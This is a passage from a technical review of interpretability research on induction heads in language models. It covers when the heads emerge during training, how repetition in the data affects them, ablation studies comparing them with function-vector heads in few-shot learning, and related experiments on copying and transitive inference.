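With $B = 16$ and $C = 1{,}024$, the numerator is about 574,000 and the denominator is $2.79 \times 73.5 = 205$, so the heads should emerge after about 2,800 updates. Each update covers $16 \times 1{,}024 = 16{,}384$ tokens, which makes 46 million tokens. Three actual runs with these settings averaged about 3,200 updates.

Doubling the context length cuts the number of updates by 35%, and doubling the batch size cuts it by 23%. But each update then covers twice as many tokens. The number of tokens until the heads emerge is

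$$U B C = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

so it rises by 30% when the context doubles and by 55% when the batch does.

Across 35 models, the predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the law's accuracy, because both numbers contain the product $BC$, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. A stricter test is to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit. In five such tests, the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variance, which is still very good for a formula with three fitted numbers.

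Model size made no significant difference, though a modest effect is possible. The fit's 95% confidence interval allows a model 100 times larger to form the heads up to about 1.8 times sooner or later. Every model above 350 million weights belongs to the Pythia family, which used one batch size and one context length throughout, so for large models the evidence supports the claim about size much better than it supports the two exponents. In the full-scale models of Olsson and colleagues, the jumps also came in the same window at every size.

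A model that forms the heads sooner can end up with a higher loss. With a fixed budget of a billion tokens and a context of 1,024, Aoyama and colleagues got the lowest final loss with a batch size of 64, although larger batches made the heads emerge after fewer updates, up to a point.

### How often and how reliably pairs repeat

A circuit that repeats earlier pairs is useful only if pairs do repeat. The models trained on web text never formed induction heads with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, and more than 95% of passages that short contain no repeated pair. A short context does not itself prevent induction, since Tom Lieberum reported in a comment published with the 2022 paper that models easily learned it from artificial sequences with a context length of 4.

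Aoyama and colleagues describe repetition with two numbers:

- **Frequency** is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context.
- **Reliability** is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before.

In the sequence "A B C D E F A B E F", the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, A and E, are followed by the same token as the first time (B and F), so the reliability is 0.5.

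To vary the two numbers separately, they generated text from the token-pair statistics of real English and controlled the repeats in the second half of each 64-token sequence. They trained 60 models in this way. Induction heads formed when reliability was above roughly

$$0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

For induction heads to form when 10% of tokens are repeats, about 37% of those repeats must be followed by the same token as before. When 90% of tokens are repeats, about 16% is enough. How reliably a repeat is followed by the same token matters more than how often repeats occur. Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens were repeats and 90% of those were followed by the same token as before, but not when the two percentages were swapped, although both kinds of data contain the same number of repeated pairs.

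This boundary does not carry over directly to real text. In the web text used for the main experiments, cut into passages of 1,024 tokens, 46% of tokens are repeats and 14% of those are reliable. The formula requires a reliability of about 21%, yet models trained on this text do form induction heads. Part of the reason may be that the formula is based on shorter sequences. Another likely reason is that all tokens in the artificial text had the same chance of repeating reliably. In real text, a piece of a name such as "Durs" is almost always followed by the same token within a document, while "the" rarely is, and the average does not show this difference.

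Other properties of the data mattered mainly near the boundary. Aoyama and colleagues also built artificial languages in which they controlled how common each token was, whether a token affected the next one, and whether tokens fell into categories with similar successors. When repeats were frequent and reliable, heads with high prefix-matching scores formed in every language where tokens affected their successors. At 10% frequency and 30% reliability, they formed only in the language that also had categories and word-like frequencies, with a few very common tokens and many rare ones. This resembles Chan and colleagues' finding that such frequencies let a model learn from context and memorise at the same time. The results are less clear for languages where tokens did not affect their successors, because some models scored low on prefix matching but high on other measures of copying.

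### Why a longer context helps here and hurts in toy models

In the theories of small models, a longer context delays the circuit. Experiments with artificial data agree. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained small transformers on associative recall, a version of the item-label task in which each item and each label is a single token. With $N$ pairs in the context and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the plateau lasted

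$$0.55\,V^{0.79}\,N^{2.25}$$

training steps. The exponent of $N$ is close to the quadratic law that Muşat and colleagues derived. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that it is so high because the model must learn two narrow attention patterns together, each of which gets harder to find as the context grows. In natural text, the delay disappears if we count updates and shrinks if we count tokens. The table shows the effect of going from 256 to 1,024, measured in pairs for the first two rows and in tokens for the others, with the batch size fixed:

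| Setting | Updates multiplied by | Training tokens multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Item-label theory | 16 | 64 |
| Transformers on associative recall | 23 | 91 |
| Markov-chain theory, every prediction counted | 2.6 | 10 |
| Language models on web text | 0.42 | 1.7 |

The figure for associative recall extends the fitted formula beyond the sizes tested.

Model size cannot explain the reversal, because the two-layer, 50-million-weight models of Aoyama and colleagues follow the same law as the rest. The optimiser alone cannot explain it either. Zucchet and colleagues used Adam on a simpler task, in which the model had to find one relevant token and transform it, and the plateau still grew as the 0.8th power of the context length.

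A more promising difference is how much a model learns from each update. In associative recall, the model is trained only on its answer to the query, so a longer context adds distractors without adding any training signal. In language modelling, the model predicts every token, so doubling the context doubles the number of predictions behind each update and makes the gradient less noisy. The theories leave out this benefit because they use the exact average gradient, which has no noise.

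Doubling the context helps more than doubling the batch, whereas the two would help equally if noise were the only factor. By the fitted law, halving the batch while doubling the context cuts the number of updates by 16%, even though the tokens per update stay the same. A second fit, with fewer settings but three runs of each, gives a cut of only 8%, so this extra benefit is small and uncertain.

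The extra benefit could come from repetition, since longer passages contain more of it. In the web text, the frequency of repeats rises from 10% in passages of 32 tokens to 46% in passages of 1,024, and reliability rises from 5% to 14%. In associative recall, repeating the queried item in the context made the circuit form up to four times sooner, though with too much repetition the model learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most common label. But when Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of passages with repeated pairs and kept batch size and context length fixed, the heads became stronger without forming significantly earlier. The trend was towards earlier formation, and the experiment covered only a handful of settings, so repetition may still affect timing.

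A longer context is probably still harder to search in natural text. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the other two effects outweigh this difficulty at first but then level off, so that very long contexts delay the circuit's formation again. In some of their runs, the heads formed later at the longest contexts, which weakly supports this explanation.

The models of Olsson and colleagues allow a rough check of the law. They had a context of 8,192 tokens, four times the longest in the fit, and processed about a million tokens per update. The law predicts that their induction heads would emerge after about 360 updates, or 370 million tokens, but the jump began at about 1 billion tokens in the small models and 2.5 billion in the full-scale ones. This delay fits the suspicion, but it may have another cause. In the small models, the step size was still rising towards its full value until 1.5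 billion tokens, so early updates changed the weights less than usual.

### Induction heads in a commercial model

Tests on random tokens show that a head can copy exact repeats, but not what it does on other text. Olsson and colleagues had already found heads that do more. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 also attended from a translation back to the word in the original that should come next. Another head, which scored 0.94, could classify short phrases in lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type, often skipping lines that shared a word but had a different label.

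In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at such heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. The HeadVis tool shows what an attention head does across a large sample of ordinary text. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, have since made it available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. To explain an attention score, Luger and colleagues split the residual stream into features, directions that tend to stand for one recognisable property, such as "the current token is a line break". They then write the score as a sum of interactions between features at the two positions, a method that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

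Induction heads in the early layers of Haiku 3.5 often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. In a poem, one middle-layer head attended from the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so an exact match was impossible. The pair of features that contributed most to the attention score was one for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, on the query side, and one for a line break after an "ee" sound, on the key side. The head then copied the line break exactly, as a literal induction head would, so only the matching was approximate. Other heads matched words across languages, words with their opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

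This is the same two-part design as in the small models, with features in place of token identities. It resembles Wang and colleagues' construction, in which feed-forward blocks compute new features for the induction head to compare. Luger and colleagues note that scores based on exact repeats therefore miss much of what these heads do.

Copying can also be approximate. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept-level induction heads, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy the whole word's meaning. These heads work alongside the token-level ones and are responsible for tasks such as translating single words. When Feucht and colleagues removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. The translation head described by Olsson and colleagues may be a concept-level head, since it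 scored only 0.20 on the copying test, which runs from −1 to 1.

Heads that researchers named after one task often do something different or broader on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head in an early layer known for measuring the width of a line, and found that it also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. Another head was known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it seems to find whatever the model has marked as relevant and copy it, which is close to induction but does not depend on a repeated token. They think this is probably a single general behaviour, though they have checked only a handful of examples. A head in a two-layer model trained on one artificial task has little opportunity to learn unrelated functions, so its role there is a poor guide to everything a similar head does in a language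 model.

The researchers also found a case of key composition, on which the induction circuit depends. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head gave 87% of its attention at "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an earlier "a". A head in an earlier layer had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian organisation and written features for Zambia into the position of the "a". The later head, which tends to link places that do not belong together, was responding to those features. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to the "a" fell to 8%. In the two-layer circuit, the first head writes information about the preceding token, whereas here it wrote information about the subject of the text, which could not be inferred from the "a" or the token before it.

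## Does this circuit explain how large models learn from examples in a prompt?

Large models contain induction heads, but they don't necessarily depend on them for few-shot learning. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", the right answer is "Lima", which isn't in the prompt. An induction head at the last colon would find the earlier colons and copy "Paris" or "Tokyo". Copying could work in a prompt that sorts reviews into "positive" and "negative", because the right label has usually appeared already. Researchers disagree about induction heads largely because they test different kinds of tasks and remove different heads.

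### What happens without induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed induction heads from two open language models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked all heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% (about ten heads in Llama) or 3% with their average over unrelated text. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

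Some of their tasks used the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar", so the models could learn what the labels stood for only from the examples. In one task, a sequence such as "X H X H" was Foo because two letters alternated, and a random sequence was Bar. In another, "grape shark" was Foo because it paired a fruit with an animal, and "couch soldier" was Bar because it paired furniture with a profession. A harder version had four kinds of pairs and four labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ten examples for the two-label tasks and twenty for the four-label one:

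| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, alternating letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs with four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, alternating letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
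| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2, word pairs with four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Guessing gives 50% with two labels and 25% with four, so Llama lost almost everything it had learned about the alternating letters.

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples in a prompt improved accuracy on ordinary language tasks, compared with no examples. When the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing 1% of Llama's heads reduced this improvement by 64% if they were induction heads and by 12% if they were chosen at random. When the task was to judge the sentiment of film reviews, removing the top induction heads reduced the improvement by 113%, which means the examples slightly reduced accuracy. For detecting hate speech, however, removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

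They also kept the heads but blocked part of their attention, so that no token could attend to a token that had directly followed an earlier copy of itself. In the letter tasks, this stopped colons from attending to earlier labels. Blocking 1% of Llama's heads in this way lowered accuracy on alternating letters to 65.3%, nearly as far as removing them did. In InternLM2, blocking 3% of the heads lowered accuracy to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when they were removed. A blocked head still attends to other tokens and may copy something misleading, while the average output that replaces a removed head's output is fairly neutral.

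These results show that the heads matter and that they work by reading the labels, but not that the textbook circuit solves the task. Every label follows a colon, and each prompt had equal numbers of examples from each class, so a head that matched only the colon would copy "Foo" and "Bar" equally. To choose the right label, the model must also compare the new sequence with the earlier ones. Llama's highest-scoring induction head showed signs of this looser matching. At "ape", the second token of "grape", it attended to tokens that had followed other fruits. But the ablations don't show whether this head makes the comparison itself or relies on other parts of the model, and Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute.

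### A vector that carries the task

In 2023, two groups found another candidate mechanism, using methods described in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026). Hendel, Geva and Globerson took a task vector directly from the residual stream after a model had read some examples, and inserted it while the model processed a new query. Todd and colleagues built a similar vector, which they called a function vector, from the outputs of a few attention heads. Adding this vector to the residual stream of an unrelated prompt made several large models perform the task, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026).

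Todd and colleagues found the heads by intervention:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "France" might be followed by "Tokyo". The prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

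Writing $o_h$ for the output of head $h$, $\bar{o}_h$ for its average over intact prompts and $\tilde{c}$ for a shuffled prompt with correct answer $y$, the score of the head is

$$\text{score}(h) = P\big(y \mid \tilde{c},\; o_h := \bar{o}_h\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde{c}\big)$$

The function vector is the sum of $\bar{o}_h$ over the highest-scoring heads. Averaging removes most of what is specific to one prompt, such as a copied city, and keeps what a task's prompts share. A high score therefore suggests that a head carries information about the task.

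### Two overlapping sets of heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and 19 others to test the models, with ten examples in each prompt.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different heads. In seven models the two sets did not overlap, and in the rest they shared 5% to 15% of their heads. But the scores were correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked in about the same range for function-vector score.

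This correlation complicates any ablation that selects heads by one score alone. Removing the top 8% of heads by induction score, for example, also removes a function-vector head at the 92nd percentile for induction. In Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. Removing more heads made the effects of the induction and function-vector ablations more similar, as one would expect if the two sets of heads increasingly overlapped.

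They then repeated the experiment, but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap was wider in larger models. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally, so a mechanism may not keep its importance as models grow.

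Crosbie and Shutova made no such correction, so some of the damage they measured may have come from removing heads that also carry task information. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a similar explanation, distinguishing heads that recognise the task, mainly by attending to the labels in the examples, from heads that use the meaning of the query to choose an answer. The top induction heads rank fairly high among the first group, so removing them would also make the model worse at recognising which labels are possible.

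The heads that score high on both measures stay in place in both experiments, so the results can't show which of their two functions matters. Few-shot tests also slightly favor function-vector heads, because the function-vector score measures how much a head helps with few-shot prompts, whereas the induction score comes from random tokens. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

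### Two measures that disagree

Yin and Steinhardt also measured in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues had, by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. By this measure the ranking reversed, and induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, though the difference shrank as the models grew. The choice of measure explains much of the conflict with the earlier work, which rarely tested few-shot prompts.

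Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated both tests on models of up to 3 billion weights and also plotted the increase in loss at every position. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then stayed roughly level. Removing induction heads raised the loss more and more as the context grew. Subtracting the loss at one position from the loss at another cancels out a roughly constant increase, so the result hides much of what function-vector heads contribute.

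Olsson and colleagues had also noticed that, by this measure, removing most heads other than induction heads seemed to improve in-context learning. Some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of the language or from the context. If an ablation damages the model's ability to use general knowledge, the context can contribute more to predicting these tokens, so the score rises even though the model has become worse.

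Kapl and colleagues compared a standard model with a "grown" model and a "looped" model. The grown model starts training with few layers and gains more by copying existing ones. The looped model applies the same block of layers twice. In all three, few-shot accuracy depended more on function-vector heads than on induction heads. But removing many induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, even with the top function-vector heads left in place.

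This may be because the grown model was enlarged by copying layers, which multiplied its existing induction heads. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two that had formed before the first new layers were added. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends on how it was built as well as on its size.

### Heads that change role

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models, using eight snapshots of each. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no heads that made the opposite change.

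They suggest that a model first learns induction heads, which copy from earlier text, and that some of these later develop into function-vector heads, which are more useful for few-shot tasks. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising long afterwards, which fits this idea. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so not all of them can have developed this way.

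Another explanation is that these heads do several jobs at once. A head that attends to more kinds of positions will score lower on the induction test even if it can still copy. Yin and Steinhardt think this less likely, because function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter for few-shot accuracy. But that shows only that a head can be useful without induction. It doesn't show what happened inside the heads whose scores changed. Testing whether induction is a necessary stage requires intervening in training.

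### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did this with models of a billion weights. They trained one normally. For the other, they left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already occurred together in the same text. In "A B C A B", for example, the model still reads the second B but isn't trained to predict it. This removed about 32% of the tokens from the loss.

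The method worked. After 5,000 steps, the normal model continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, and the altered model did so 13.3% of the time. A third model, which ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so the choice of tokens caused the drop. The normal model had 12 heads with prefix-matching scores above 0.8 at some point in training, and the altered model had one. Of the altered model's ten highest-scoring heads, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to.

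Few-shot learning survived where the task was something other than copying. The table shows accuracy in percent at the end of training, with five examples per prompt:

| Test | Normal training | No reward for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the first of three words | 94.9 | 19.1 |
| Name a country's capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Average of 34 tasks that call for more than copying | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| The same 34 tasks, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |
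| Classify sentiment | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| Classify sentiment, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 2.7 | 36.8 |

The sentiment results help reconcile the two sides. The normal model chose among the labels in its examples and almost never gave a different one, even though researchers usually count sentiment classification as a task that requires understanding. Crosbie and Shutova's tasks were all classifications of this kind, so it makes sense that induction heads mattered in them. For capitals, translations or plurals, the examples show what kind of answer to give, but the model has to get the answer itself from its weights.

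Function-vector heads also formed in the altered model, and its few-shot performance depended on them. The sudden appearance of many strong induction heads is therefore not a necessary stage. A weaker version of the stepping-stone idea remains possible, because the altered model still had some prefix matching. Some of that prefix matching may come from chance features of the starting weights. When Şahin and colleagues gave an untrained model the output of a trained layer that contained previous-token heads, the untrained model's highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122 without any training.

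A stricter version also ignored pairs of tokens that merely resembled an earlier pair, which excluded more than half of the tokens. It averaged only 10.9% on the 34 tasks, or 12.8% with the right answer kept out of the examples. Either looser copying helps with these tasks, or the model had too little left to learn from. The main comparison used one training run of each kind, though two further runs and a pair of larger models gave similar results. Accuracy was low on many tasks, so the experiment can't show whether harder kinds of few-shot learning would survive as well.

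### How well defined are function-vector heads?

The rival explanation also has unresolved problems. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that erasing the activity of function-vector heads makes few-shot learning collapse. Injecting the vector can make a model predict a token of the right type, such as a capital city, but this is easier than predicting the right answer.

Different methods also pick out different heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* selects the heads whose output on a task differs most from their usual output, without using interventions to search for them. On one task, this method and Todd and colleagues' method agreed on only two of ten heads, but the best vector from each set transferred the task equally well, with a score of 0.40. Several sets of heads may carry much the same information,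 so no one list should be treated as definitive.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) tested candidate heads in three Pythia models and found that some helped produce the correct answer while others worked against it. One group that worked against the correct answer on one task helped the model give correct antonyms on another. Ablating both kinds of heads together measures only their net effect.

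### Does the small task-recognition circuit match?

The task-recognition circuit that Gibson and colleagues found in two-layer models also condenses the context into one vector, and the rest of the answer comes from the weights. The circuit retrieves the transition table of a Markov chain learned in training, much as a language model might identify from "France: Paris" that the task is to name capitals and then retrieve "Lima" for "Peru".

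The order of learning can also be similar, with induction heads forming first and the task vector later. But the small model loses its ability to handle new chains when it switches to task recognition, whereas the Pythia models keep strong induction heads until the end of training.

The details match less well. The small model builds its vector in a single attention layer, whereas a language model's function vector is a sum over many heads in different layers, some of which may oppose the others. Gibson and colleagues also traced the steps before and after the vector, while the evidence from large models is mostly about what happens when researchers move or erase it. The small circuit illustrates well how a task vector can work, but it doesn't show that language models build theirs the same way.

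### Copying the right successor

Plain copying also has trouble when the same token has had several successors. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues built sequences from blocks that contain the same tokens in different orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". In the second block "c" is followed by "a", and in the third by "b". A head that attends equally to every token that has directly followed "c" doesn't distinguish the right successor from the others. In a harder version, the blocks formed larger repeating patterns.

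The Qwen2.5 models rely on induction heads to predict these sequences, and the researchers found two kinds. Induction heads in early layers attended to all successors alike. As the sequence went on, some in later layers came to attend to successors from the right kind of block. The researchers found the same division in ordinary sentences. In a text that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, when "San" appeared again, a late-layer head attended more to the city that fitted the sentence, while an early-layer head attended to both about equally.

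The later heads depend on others that gather information about the preceding tokens. One of these, in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, looks like an ordinary previous-token head. When it was removed, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors but barely distinguished between the blocks they came from. If the removed head had supplied only the identity of the previous token, the induction head should have stopped finding successors at all. The removed head was therefore passing on information about a longer stretch of text, which earlier layers had probably collected.

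This extends the induction circuit in the same direction as the constructions that match several symbols at once. But it is still copying, because the correct token has already appeared in the right context. Saanum and colleagues say it is unclear whether such a circuit could work out abstract relations from a few examples.

### When the answer has to be inferred

*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a case where the context contains no answer to copy. Each context ranked seven images, from A at the top to G at the bottom, but compared only neighbours (A with B, B with C and so on), in both orders. Every sequence used a new ranking. A two-layer attention-only model learned to answer questions about these neighbouring pairs. The researchers then asked it about pairs such as B and D, which requires transitive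 inference, in this case concluding that B ranks above D because B ranks above C and C ranks above D.

The model failed on pairs that required a chain of reasoning. It had formed previous-token heads and induction heads, and it answered the training questions by looking up the same pair in the context. It beat chance only on pairs that included A or G, which need no such chain because A wins all its comparisons and G loses all of its own. Adding feed-forward blocks didn't help.

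The architecture could do the task, because models that were also trained on distant pairs learned to answer them. The original training data did not indicate that the relation was transitive, so a look-up was a good solution. The experiment therefore shows which solution a small model tends to learn, not the limit of what it can compute. The tendency also depended on where the model stored the ranking. When the ranking stayed the same throughout training, the model could memorise it in its weights, and it did generalise to distant pairs.

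Training the model on in-context linear regression instead also restored transitive inference. This model had no visible induction circuit, but it could compare distant items without any training on rankings. Regression can do this by giving each item a number that represents its rank.

If the items are orthogonal vectors and the model fits their ranks by gradient descent from zero, the first step gives A a positive rank and G a negative one. Every other item wins one comparison and loses one, so its rank stays at zero. The second step corrects the remaining errors and gives B and F a rank, and the third does the same for C and E. A model that takes only one step would be unable to compare B with D, but its average accuracy would still rise with distance, because all pairs at least five places apart include A or G. The rise that Geerts and colleagues observed is therefore weak evidence of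 a complete ranking. The model's internal vectors for the pairs were also arranged by distance, which is stronger evidence.

Geerts and colleagues also gave seven language models ranking problems in words and told them to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle. Every model except the smallest answered better with the number line. The advantage was greatest when the ranking contradicted real-world knowledge, such as a goldfish being larger than a whale, so that the models had to rely on the prompt. The researchers didn't examine these models' internal activity, so the mechanism behind the improvement is unknown.
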